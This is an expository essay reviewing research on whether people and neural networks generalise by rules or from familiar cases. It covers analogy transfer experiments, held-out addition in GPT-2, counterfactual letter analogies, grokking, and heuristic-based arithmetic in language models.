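These experiments don't strictly test novelty, because physicists have seen many problems about blocks and springs. Experts and novices also differ less sharply than it first appears. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts judged mainly by deep structure but did worse when surface features were similar. Novices relied mainly on surface features but could use principles.

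### The tumour and the fortress

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested people on a problem that was new to nearly all of them. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy it also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

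Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that only small groups can pass safely. He divides his army and sends a small group down each road, and they all arrive together. In one experiment, researchers told participants that the story might help. Of those who read it, 76 percent found the solution to the tumour problem, at least in part, compared with 8 percent of those who read no story. In another version, the general divides his army in the same way, but to stage an impressive parade. This story has the same setting and solution but a different problem, and 49 percent of its readers found the solution to the tumour problem, so it helped less than the first story but more than no story.

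The more important experiment tested whether people needed the hint. Participants memorised three stories, including the fortress story, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 people told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Only 3 of the 15 who got no hint did, and two of those three gave partial solutions and said they had not thought to use the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

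Novick and Holyoak (1991) infer from results like these that retrieving a relevant case is an important separate step, and that people have difficulty doing it unaided. The distinction between retrieving and applying also matters for principles. A model may be able to explain why the satisfaction chart is deceptive when asked, yet draw it without comment otherwise. A test that mentions deception in the question gives the model a hint, so it measures whether the model can apply the principle, not whether it recognizes that the principle is relevant.

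Recognition depends heavily on similarity. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) tested students whose psychology textbook described the tumour problem and its solution. Three to seven days after a class on the problem, the students read in a laboratory about a broken filament inside a sealed lightbulb. A strong laser could mend the filament but would break the glass. Without any hint, 81 percent suggested using several weak lasers, compared with 10 percent of students with other textbooks. Lasers resemble the X-rays in the tumour problem much more than soldiers do. In a second experiment, both surface and structural features affected whether people thought of the earlier case unaided, but structural features mattered more for whether they could use it once someone pointed it out.

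Each view may be right about a different step in solving a new problem. Holyoak and Koh suggest that people recall an old problem when it shares enough features with the new one, whether or not those features matter to the solution. This is close to the coverage view. Using the old problem to solve the new one seems closer to the distinct-competence view, because people have to match the parts of one problem to the parts of the other.

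### Comparing two cases

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, tried to help people notice the connection. When people read a single story, asking them to summarise it, stating the underlying principle or adding a diagram did little to make them use the solution unprompted. Giving people two stories and asking how they were alike worked better. In the second story, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water at once. People who described the similarity well were more likely to solve the tumour problem. Gick and Holyoak concluded that these people had formed a schema, a general description of the problem and its solution.

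In this first attempt, people always compared the two stories, so the benefit might have come simply from reading two of them. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) separated reading the stories from comparing them, and tested whether the benefit lasted when people did an unrelated task before the tumour problem.

| Preparation | Gap before the tumour problem | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
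|---|---|---|---|
| Two stories, no comparison | None | 16% | 74% |
| Two stories, compared | None | 47% | 68% |
| Two stories, compared | 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| Two stories, compared | One week | 7% | 47% |
| Three stories, compared with detailed questions | One week | 74% | 91% |

When the problem came straight after the stories, comparing them nearly tripled the share of people who solved it unaided but made no clear difference once they had the hint, so comparing helped people recognise that the solution applied. When people spent just half an hour in between on a questionnaire for another experiment, the unaided rate fell to about 10 percent, as expected of people who had read no story. Catrambone and Holyoak attribute this mainly to the change of context, since a week's delay lowered the rate little further. In the last row, they also reworded the tumour problem to mention rays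 reaching the tumour "all at once", as the soldiers had reached the fortress.

The results in the first two rows are hard to explain by the number of cases alone, because both groups had read the same two stories. They also fit poorly with a strong distinct-competence view. People did not need a ready-made principle, and stating one alongside a single story had not helped much. Whatever they gained came from the stories, and they easily lost access to it. The results better fit a mixed position, in which people build an abstraction by comparing varied cases and can then use it without recalling those cases. This position agrees with the coverage view that the abstraction comes from cases, and with the distinct-competence view that it is more than a store of them.

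This interpretation is tentative, partly because the samples were small. Each of the first two groups had only 19 people, and the last row combines two groups with 23 people in all. Those who compared the stories also spent more effort on them, which may have affected the results. Catrambone and Holyoak tried to rule this out by having the other group write second summaries, but too few people in either group then solved the problem unaided for the experiment to settle the question. They also cite research on statistics and algebra in which teaching an abstract rule together with examples produced substantial transfer. So the failure of a stated principle alongside one story does not show that explanations are useless.

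Comparison can also produce the wrong abstraction. Without guidance, people often wrote that both stories had a hero who saved the day, which is true but does not help solve the tumour problem. When Catrambone and Holyoak replaced general questions about the stories' goals, obstacles and methods with more detailed ones, the share who mentioned a relevant feature rose from 26 to 86 percent. But only somebody who already knew the solution could have written the detailed questions. Similarly, if the company's staff asked a model to compare a forged diploma with a misleading chart, they would have to know already that the two have in common what an audience will believe before they could tell it to consider that.

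## Experiments that take the familiar cases away

Unlike psychologists, who cannot control what people encountered before an experiment, researchers who train a network can choose its training cases. They can withhold every case that resembles a test item, keep enough of the others to show the rule, and see whether the network still gets the item right. If its accuracy falls sharply, it was depending on the missing cases, whereas if its accuracy hardly changes, what it learned from more distant cases was enough.

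The remaining cases have to be enough to infer the ones removed. A failure means little when nobody could have succeeded, as with the random lookup tables of Chang and colleagues. But someone who has learned to add can work out 47 + 48 without having seen that sum before, so a network that fails on it has not learned what that person has.

### The word "film"

Dasgupta and colleagues applied their three training conditions to a small network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The distractor was the word "film", which appears in about half of the reviews and is no more common in positive reviews than in negative ones. They withheld one combination of verdict and word from training, then tested the network on it. Suppose the withheld reviews were the positive ones containing "film".

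| Condition | Training reviews | Accuracy on the withheld reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Positive without "film", negative with "film" | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | Positive and negative, all without "film" | 84% |
| Partial exposure | Positive without "film", negative with and without "film" | 30.1% |

In the cue-conflict condition, the network could have used either the word or the tone of the review, and it mostly used the word, which is easier to learn. When "film" never appeared in training, the network learned to use tone and did well on reviews containing the unfamiliar word. But when the training data included negative reviews containing "film", its accuracy dropped to 30 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The exemplar bias, which is the difference in accuracy between the last two conditions, is 54 percentage points.

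The coverage view made the same odd prediction about the company's honest charts, that correctly labelled examples could make a model worse. Dasgupta and colleagues found this effect in photographs of celebrities too. Networks recognised blond men as male 75 percent of the time when the training data contained no blond women, but only 60 percent when it included them. The added examples all fit the rule, so they gave a learner that had already found it no reason to change.

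Under partial exposure, every training review that contained "film" was negative, so a cautious learner might reasonably give the word some weight. To test whether such a correlation explains the failure, Dasgupta and colleagues tried other mixtures of simple data points and of photographs in which the distractor was just as strongly correlated with the right answer. Accuracy on the test combination was much higher, so the correlation alone does not explain the failure. However, their definitions imply that any other mixture with the same correlation must contain some examples of the test combination. The control therefore put back the cases that the main experiment had removed, and someone who holds the coverage view would expect that to help.

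On a simpler task, sorting points on a plane, exemplar bias in neural networks fell between that of the linear models and that of the Gaussian processes, and tended to increase with network size. The bias also depended on more than the type of learner. A linear model developed the bias when the researchers gave it an extra input that combined the two features, and lost it when they penalised the model for using many inputs. A preference for simple explanations can therefore make a learner behave as if it follows a rule, even when it could do otherwise.

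All of these networks were small and trained from scratch. A present-day language model's training data includes plenty of praise and complaints that contain the word "film", so this particular distractor would probably not lead it to a wrong answer.

### A hole in the addition table

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, removed cases from a task with a well-known rule, addition. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, to add two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70 percent of the 10,000 possible sums, it got all the others right.

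They then withheld a block of sums instead, those in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60. On a grid of all the sums, with the first number along one side and the second along the other, these form a square of 441. They trained the model on the rest, which was more than 95 percent of the grid and included every number in at least one sum. The model answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed in the middle, leaving what Hu and colleagues call a "hole".

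The random split shows that the model needed training data close to the missing sums, rather than more data overall. When the researchers withheld a square half as wide, so that every missing sum had a close neighbour in training, GPT-2 got everything right. Wider squares produced lower accuracy. Holes also appeared when the researchers moved the square, extended the table to numbers below 500 or repeated the rarer numbers so that all were equally common in training. They found holes in four other tasks, including a word problem about counting rabbits and chickens by their heads and legs. Holes appeared even when they withheld a square in a set-up that had previously led small networks to form a circuit for modular addition.

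Hu and colleagues conclude that these models reason from cases. They mean that removing certain cases from training makes a model fail on certain questions, not that the model looks up stored sums. A testable coverage view needs this kind of causal evidence. Hu and colleagues also chose the measure of distance before seeing the results, so they could not have fitted it to the model's mistakes.

The training sums were consistent with addition working differently inside the square, just as Kripke's examples were consistent with quus. No person who had learned to add would consider that possibility, but GPT-2 in effect behaved as if addition might work differently there.

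### Larger models and unfamiliar digits

The results are less clear for larger models. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to add in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. They withheld a much bigger square, 300 by 300, from a table of numbers up to 700. The model still got 97.5 percent of the sampled sums inside the square right, compared with nearly 100 percent after training on a random split.

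Hu and colleagues count this as another hole, because the errors were concentrated in one area and training on the square would have removed them. That seems too strong, since the model nearly always got sums in the middle of the square right, even though they were about 150 away from the nearest training sum. A model that had learned the rule but made occasional errors would produce much the same result. The researchers suggest that stronger models may be able to use more distant cases. Unless a defender of coverage says in advance how distant, this suggestion fits any level of success.

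Another explanation is that GPT-3.5 had already learned a good deal about addition before fine-tuning. Researchers can remove sums from the fine-tuning data, but not from OpenAI's earlier training data. Hu and colleagues studied this problem with Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. When they trained a network of the same design from scratch on base-9 addition, its accuracy was 30 percent inside a withheld square and 92 percent on a random split. When they started from Meta's trained model, there was no clear drop in accuracy inside the square. The errors fell along certain diagonals, both inside and outside it.

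Hu and colleagues then replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The rule stayed the same, and the model learned the training sums almost perfectly, but the hole came back. The model could not apply whatever it had gained from its earlier training to digits written in another way. They take this as evidence that earlier training gives a model useful habits for particular notations, not a general ability to find rules. For the company's principle, the equivalent would be a model that recognises a misleading chart in English but has to learn about such charts again in a code where every letter stands for another.

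Hu and colleagues also removed examples from a prompt instead of from training. They gave GPT-3.5 ten worked examples of base-9 addition before asking it for a sum. Five were random, and five differed from the test sum by a single digit. Leaving out the near-copies hurt performance far more than leaving out the random examples, on all 14 sums tested. They had chosen sums that the model could rarely do without examples but usually could with them, so the finding concerns an unfamiliar task. On a task that a model can already do, a few random examples may be enough to indicate what to do.

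### When the model shows its work

Adding 47 and 48 in one step is hard for people too, so most would add 7 and 8, write down 5, carry 1, and then add 4, 4 and 1. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out these column-by-column steps, a method called a scratchpad, and withheld the same square from the training data.

Accuracy improved greatly for squares at least 20 wide and fell less sharply as the squares grew. The model now got sums such as 42 + 43 right, where no column carries. But it still failed in two triangular regions, on sums like 47 + 48 and 57 + 58, which the researchers explained by the steps involved. Two numbers in the forties always fall inside the withheld square, so no training sum required the model to add 4 and 4 in the tens column with a 1 carried over. It had seen 4 + 4 = 8 many times in the units column, which is why it could solve 42 + 43. Similarly, no training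 sum required it to add 5 and 5 in the tens column and carry the result into the hundreds.

Hu and colleagues see this as case-based reasoning again, applied to steps instead of whole sums. The model could repeat steps it had seen but could not adapt them. The pattern also supports part of the distinct-competence view, which predicts that a model will handle new combinations when it has all the parts and fail when one is missing. The model combined familiar steps into sums it had never seen, but failed when a sum needed an unfamiliar step.

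A person who knows 4 + 4 and how to add one can work out "4 + 4 + 1" without learning it as a separate fact. The model failed because it treated the expression as a single item to be learned, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn say that people learn words. A model could have the same difficulty with the company's principle. It might learn to estimate what a customer will believe and what a patient will believe as two separate items, and have nothing to draw on when estimating what a juror will believe.

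### Teaching the procedure

Hu and colleagues thought that scratchpads failed because they give the model worked examples without the reason for each step. They proposed rule-following fine-tuning, in which each training example begins with a short program for column addition. The model must then work through the sum by quoting the line of the program it is about to carry out, restating the current values and writing down the new ones.

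The tests used longer numbers than any in training. Llama-2, trained on numbers of one to five digits, added nine-digit numbers correctly 91 percent of the time, compared with less than 40 percent after scratchpad training. After only 100 examples with numbers of one to five digits, GPT-3.5 got more than 95 percent of 12-digit sums right, a level it did not reach even with 5,000 scratchpad examples. The rules can also be written in ordinary English instead of code, and the method worked for base-9 addition and for joining the last letters of a list of names.

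The models chose the right line of the program every time, and their remaining errors came from carrying it out wrongly, for instance by removing two digits from a list when the line specified one. People who add long numbers by hand make similar mistakes.

Whether this is understanding depends partly on what counts as a rule. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that following a rule always requires remembering something. For example, a person who adds column by column has to know that 2 + 7 is 9. The paper calls such remembered facts "unit rules" and counts reasoning as rule-based if it needs a finite number of them and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them.

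A defender of the coverage view could accept this definition. Column addition needs a sum for each pair of digits, with or without a carried 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations. It also needs a few operations for moving along the columns. On this view, a model trained on all of these has covered the task, and "rule-based" only means that the list is short. The definition even allows some plain memorising, since a training set of reasonable size could contain the whole table of sums up to 99.

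But there are about 8 × 10²³ pairs of 12-digit numbers. A model that handles nearly all of them after 100 short examples is reusing a few parts in a new and longer arrangement, not covering the pairs in the way GPT-2 covered the edges of its square. This reuse is what people who hold the distinct-competence view mean by recombination. Both sides can therefore describe the result correctly, one as coverage of the steps and the other as competence in putting them together. They still disagree about where the parts come from and whether the model can change them.

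GPT-3.5 clearly did not learn everything it used from the 100 examples, since it could already add single digits and read code. Hu and colleagues suggest that models acquire the ability to follow rules in their earlier training, and stronger models did need fewer examples. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 did as well with 20,000 examples as the smaller version did with 150,000. A weaker OpenAI model given the same 100 examples as GPT-3.5 could handle only numbers of up to about eight digits.

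Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the program from the input made little difference and sometimes helped, while removing the line-by-line quotations from the output hurt performance most. So the trained model had learned to reproduce the rules without using the copy in its input, and writing them out helped it carry out the steps correctly. In Hills's terms, someone who understands why we carry at ten can also adjust when the reason changes. A good test would be to give the model trained on ordinary addition a program that carries at nine, and see whether it follows the new program or keeps reproducing the old one.

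There is some evidence that models can follow a new program without fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 did well on base-9 addition when Hu and colleagues put five worked examples with explicit rules into its prompt. Plain examples and scratchpads helped much less. On ordinary addition, GPT-3.5 did worse with the explicit rules than when it simply answered.

Unlike addition, a principle about deception can't be reduced to a list of 200 combinations. The company could train its model to recite "work out what the reader will believe, compare it with the facts, check whether the presenter's choice made the difference". Reciting the steps might keep the model from skipping one, as it did for addition. But each step is an open-ended judgment, and the model could recite the first one and still misjudge what a reader of a cut-off bar chart will believe.

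### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers outside the large AI companies cannot retrain the companies' best models with certain cases removed from the training data, but they can change the conventions of a task so that familiar cases point to the wrong answer. To test the principle about false impressions, they could describe an office where everyone writes guesses in green ink and checked figures in black, and ask whether a clerk may write a guess in black. Because no text on deception covers the use of black ink, a model would have to work out what the clerk's colleagues would believe.

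The best-known tests of this kind use letter strings. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such problems better on average than a group of students, and concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) suspected that GPT-3 might be repeating training data, so they gave it problems in a shuffled alphabet.

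Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, did this more systematically. They changed the positions of 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols such as punctuation marks, and always showed the new order. In one of their alphabets b and u trade places, so a u c d are consecutive letters. People got about 75 percent of the problems right and did about equally well in every alphabet. GPT-3 got 49 percent right, GPT-3.5 got 35 percent, and GPT-4 got 45 percent. All three did worse in shuffled alphabets than in the normal one, and worse still with symbols.

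Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could follow the order of the new alphabets. When asked for the letter before or after a given one, GPT-4 was almost always right, even when the alphabet was made of symbols. It therefore seemed able to do this part of the task, but it still failed the whole task more often when the alphabet was unfamiliar. This pattern favours the coverage view, provided that the researchers have tested every part of the task.

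Lewis and Mitchell extended the comparison to number puzzles in a longer paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with a pattern and one blank to fill in, normally at the bottom right.

| Number puzzles | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 81% |
| Blank in a random position | 77% | 48% |
| Digits replaced by symbols | 70% | 79% |

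Moving the blank made GPT-4 much less accurate, although it correctly identified the blank's position each time the researchers asked. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its accuracy. So an unfamiliar appearance does not always cause errors, and it would be hard to predict which changes would. A defender of the coverage view could say that GPT-4's training data contained many patterns in many notations, but few that had to be completed in the middle. That explanation is plausible, but it was devised to fit results that were already known.

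The letter problems above were the simplest that Lewis and Mitchell used, and people also did poorly on harder ones. When the researchers added a complication, such as reversing the second string or doubling each of its letters, people's accuracy fell to 36 percent and GPT-4's to 27 percent. With three complications, the figures were 26 and 20 percent. Once the problems were hard enough, shuffling the alphabet made little further difference to accuracy.

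### Was counting the missing part?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the critics had overlooked the role of counting. They argued that solving a problem in a shuffled alphabet requires converting letters into positions, which involves counting, and that language models are bad at this. A model might therefore fail these problems even if it can reason by analogy.

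They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. Nobody told it to use code for counting, but it often did. For example, it would find that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17, then move the last letter of the other string by two places. GPT-4 did about as well as people with code and significantly worse without it. The result was nearly the same for an alphabet the researchers had just made up, so GPT-4 had not simply memorised published answers.

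GPT-4 still missed 50 of the 120 problems. In 23 of those, it followed a different rule that also fit the example, which people do about as often when they go wrong. In one set of ten problems, a string grew by a letter two places further on in the alphabet. In the nine that GPT-4 got wrong, it assumed the gap was one place instead of using code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the gap and got the answer right. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence that counting was the obstacle.

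However, their comparison changed more than the ability to count. They told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could explain its answer and usually reasoned at length first. Some of the improvement may have come from writing out the steps, which also helped GPT-2 with addition. Testing a version that could write out its reasoning but not run code would have separated the effect of writing out steps from the effect of running code.

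Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that these problems require counting. Seeing that one letter follows another in a list only requires understanding "next" and applying it to that list, without knowing the letter's numerical position. GPT-4 had been able to do this when asked directly. Lewis and Mitchell add that code helped less with problems that involve sorting letters or repairing a sequence, where positions are less useful, and that Webb and colleagues did not test code on alphabets of symbols.

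Lewis and Mitchell seem right that people need not count to solve these problems, but GPT-4 may have to. If its method relies on letters' positions and it cannot find them, it lacks an ability it needs, whether or not people need the same one. Lewis and Mitchell's check also covered only a single step to the next letter, while many of Webb and colleagues' problems required a step of two. But if defenders of the distinct-competence view may name a new missing ability after each failure, their view becomes as hard to refute as a coverage view whose measure of distance can be adjusted. Webb and colleagues tested their explanation by supplying the ability they had named and checking whether performance improved.

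Children have also taken such tests. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports that children and adults easily carried over what they knew to unfamiliar domains, but the language models tested did not. The children's success is hard to explain by previous practice with shuffled symbols.

### Reasoning models

GPT-2, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and current models may not share their weaknesses. Many newer models are reasoning models, trained to write out long chains of steps before they answer. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left such models out because the claims they were testing were about answers given without examples or extra reasoning.

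*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) includes a related test of two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, on matrix puzzles with a pattern to complete. The puzzles' values have a range of 10 in the standard version and 1,000 in a new version. On 100 puzzles of each type, o1's accuracy fell from 88 to 86 percent and o3-mini's from 87 to 81 percent. With so few puzzles, o1's drop could easily be chance. Both drops were much smaller than GPT-4's when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank, although the two changes to the puzzles are too different for a direct comparison.

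Accuracy on the arithmetic relations fell further, from 80 to 68 percent for o1 and from 81 to 61 percent for o3-mini. As with counting, there are two possible explanations. The models may have still grasped the patterns but got the larger sums wrong, if arithmetic is a separate skill. Or they may depend on familiar cases, and do better with small sums because they have met those most often. Deciding between these explanations would require testing the models on the large sums alone, then checking whether they could complete the puzzles whose sums they had got right.

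## Whether enough varied data makes a network form a rule

Removing familiar cases can reveal what a network depends on, but developers usually add cases instead. If the company adds enough varied deceptions, its model might stop relying on similar cases and form a general procedure for spotting deception. The mixed position, applied to networks, is that broad coverage causes a rule-like mechanism to form. It predicts that enough varied data will change how a network works, as well as letting it handle more inputs. Test scores would rise whether or not this change occurred, so researchers have to examine the network's internals or test how it learns something new.

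### Grokking

The clearest example of such a change is grokking, which researchers discovered by accident. Beckmann and Queloz recount that someone forgot to stop a training run before going on vacation, and the network, which had long since memorised its training data, abruptly began to get new cases right.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this question in a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. Beckmann and Queloz use the same task to illustrate principled understanding. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained the network on a random 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the same data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

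The finished network adds numbers as angles on a circle, using five different spacings, called frequencies. At frequency 14, moving from one number to the next turns 14/113 of a full circle. To add 55 and 71, the network starts with 55 at 92/113 of a turn and 71 at 90/113. Together these make one full turn plus 69/113, which is the position of 13, the right answer. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so it cannot simply add the two. If x and y are the angles of the two numbers and z is the angle of a possible answer, it works as follows:

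1. It looks up cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y.
2. It multiplies and combines them to get cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For each of the 113 possible answers, it calculates cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z. This equals 1 if the answer's angle matches the sum, and is smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies, so that a wrong answer cannot win by scoring high on only one, and gives the answer with the highest total.

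Nanda and colleagues tested this description by removing parts of the network's activity. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, but it improved slightly when they removed the other 95 percent of frequencies instead.

They then used the same technique to follow the circuit through training. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circuit, and finally lost the memorised material. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that until then, noise from the memorised answers had interfered with the general method. So for part of its training, the network contained a working rule that could not have been detected by testing its answers.

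Later studies have found similar mechanisms in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network, given the numbers as pictures, learned to use the same trigonometric formulas. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

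Researchers can also miss a rule by using the wrong tools. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a much messier method than those that add. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the method looked messy because researchers had used an analysis suited to addition, and the network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 4 equals 3⁴, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which equals 1.

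### When memorising costs more than a rule

The network had already got every training pair right by memorising, so it is not obvious why it went on to form a rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give an explanation based on weight decay, a common training method that penalises large parameters. Training then minimises

total loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

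where α sets the strength of the penalty. A network can reduce its prediction error by giving the right answers higher scores, but this usually takes larger parameters. If two circuits both get the training data right, training therefore favours the one that produces high scores with smaller parameters.

A circuit that memorises has to store something more for nearly every new example, while a general circuit already handles new examples and does not have to change. Suppose, as a simplification, that memorising costs m per example and the general circuit costs G regardless of the number of examples. The costs are then equal when the number of examples is

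D = G/m

Varma and colleagues define the critical dataset size as the size at which the memorising and general circuits are equally efficient. Training on a larger dataset shifts from the memorising circuit to the general one. The shift comes late because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

To test how the parameter size a network needs changes as its dataset grows, researchers trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough modular sums to make them rely almost entirely on the general circuit. As the dataset grew, only the memorising networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores.

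Their theory also predicted an effect that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. They took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a smaller set of correct sums. Below a certain size, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on other sums fell almost to zero. Every remaining example agreed with the rule, but there were too few to make the rule more efficient than memorising them. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the size at which this happened, as the theory also predicted.

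Near the critical size, a network can end up with a rule that accounts for only some of its answers. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six settled at middling accuracy on new pairs. In one example, accuracy stopped at 83 percent.

These results are good evidence for the mixed position in this task, because the amount of data determined which mechanism the network ended up using. But Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, since other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, although it happened more slowly. The explanation also assumes that there are no circuits between full memorisation and the general rule. The choice of examples matters as well as their number. Nanda and colleagues' training pairs were scattered at random, but when Hu and colleagues withheld a solid square of pairs from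 a similar network, it was left with a gap in what it had learned.

### Combining parts at scale

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied which kinds of variety a network needs when a task consists of recombinable parts. They created a set of these parts, called modules, each a table of numbers. Adding a few modules together produced a small network that turned inputs into outputs in its own way, and each combination counted as one task. They then trained an ordinary network to imitate the small ones. Given an input and a description of the task, it had to give the right output even for combinations it had never seen.

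With 16 modules combined three at a time, the trained network predicted outputs on the withheld combinations almost perfectly. Its R² (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was 1.00 when the description named the modules in words and 0.97 when it consisted only of example inputs and outputs. Larger networks did better, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

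A larger network can also memorise more, so one might have expected the opposite result. Redhardt and colleagues explain it much as Varma and colleagues explain grokking. They prove that a network can approximate every combination using a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, while memorising the combinations would take exponentially more. The proof shows that this smaller solution exists, but not that training will produce it.

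Scale did not help with every training set. The network generally failed on tasks that involved a module it had never seen. It did worse when some modules were rare, or when the modules fell into two groups that never appeared together. Redhardt and colleagues prove that when the groups are separated in this way, different families of tasks can produce exactly the same training data, so the learner cannot tell from the data how the groups combine. The company would have this problem if forged documents appeared only in its cases about employers and cut axes appeared only in its cases about customers. Chang and colleagues' work on substitution also supports showing different kinds of deception in the same circumstances. Uselis and colleagues likewise found that variety mattered more than quantity for images.

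Successful networks also represented the parts separately. Redhardt and colleagues could identify which modules a task combined by applying a linear formula to the network's internal activity, and the better this worked, the better the network handled new combinations. Some networks failed even when the input named the modules directly, and these networks lost that information in their later layers. They found a weaker version of the pattern in four image generators, prompted for scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt.

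They controlled coverage precisely only in artificial tasks. They write that the process that generated real data is usually unknown, so which training sets would be varied enough remains an open question. This applies to deception, since nobody has a list of its modules.

### Breadth of experience

Long, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Internalized Experience*, tested how varied training data affects a language model. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on records of actions in small worlds with fixed rules. In one world, a gripper moves blocks, and the allowed moves depend on how the blocks are arranged and what the gripper is holding. The model then had to say which actions were possible in new situations, or what would happen after an action. Other tests used computer programs.

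They varied the number of distinct sources of training examples (such as situations or programs) but kept the number of training steps the same, so models trained on more sources saw each one less often.

| Test on new cases | 50 sources | 1,600 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a possible action | 39.0% | 61.8% |
| Predicting the next state of the world | 20.8% | 46.3% |
| Predicting a program's output | 19.2% | 28.6% |
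| The same, when told the order in which lines ran | 18.0% | 37.0% |

This suggests that the company would gain more from 1,600 different deceptions than from 50 repeated 32 times. But the coverage view predicts the same gains, because more sources also put more training cases near each test case. And a model that had fully learned the rules of such a simple world would not get more than half of its next states wrong.

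Another experiment separates the two explanations better. The rules of these worlds are the same at every step, so a model that has learned them from long sequences of actions should also predict the outcomes of short ones. Long and colleagues trained one model only on sequences of 16 actions and another on a mixture of 1, 4, 8 and 16, with the same number of examples. The two were almost equally accurate at predicting the outcome of 16 actions, but for a single action, the model trained only on long sequences was 59 percentage points less accurate than the other. It had learned to handle long sequences without learning a rule it could apply once. The model trained on the mixture averaged 99 percent across all lengths. These results support the mixed position, although they come from a single training run for each mixture, and the tests used only lengths that the mixture had included.

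Adding more kinds of action had the opposite effect. When the number of action types in training rose from 5 to 20, accuracy on the same 200 questions about the original five fell from 98.7 to 47.7 percent. The total amount of training was fixed, so the model may have had less practice with each type. In a related test of which actions were possible, larger Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters also did worse as types were added, though by less. Adding more rules therefore has a different effect from adding more varied examples of one rule, and a company that trains its model on twenty principles at once may weaken the model's grasp of each.

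### Arithmetic from many narrow heuristics

A language model's training text contains an enormous number of correct sums, so if varied data reliably produced rules, the model would probably have one for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule in four language models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They studied simple problems, such as 226 − 68, that the models got right in one step.

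To find the neurons responsible for a model's arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues replaced parts of its activity on one problem with its activity on another and measured how far the answer shifted. In the smaller Llama 3, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for correct answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 would score highest, and a few more neurons could raise 158 above the other two. The researchers classified 91 percent of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind.

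"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the language models it studied do arithmetic by combining a "bag of heuristics", rather than by memorising sums or following a single procedure. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. The heuristics were the main mechanism from early in training, so they did not replace an earlier rule or give way to a later one.

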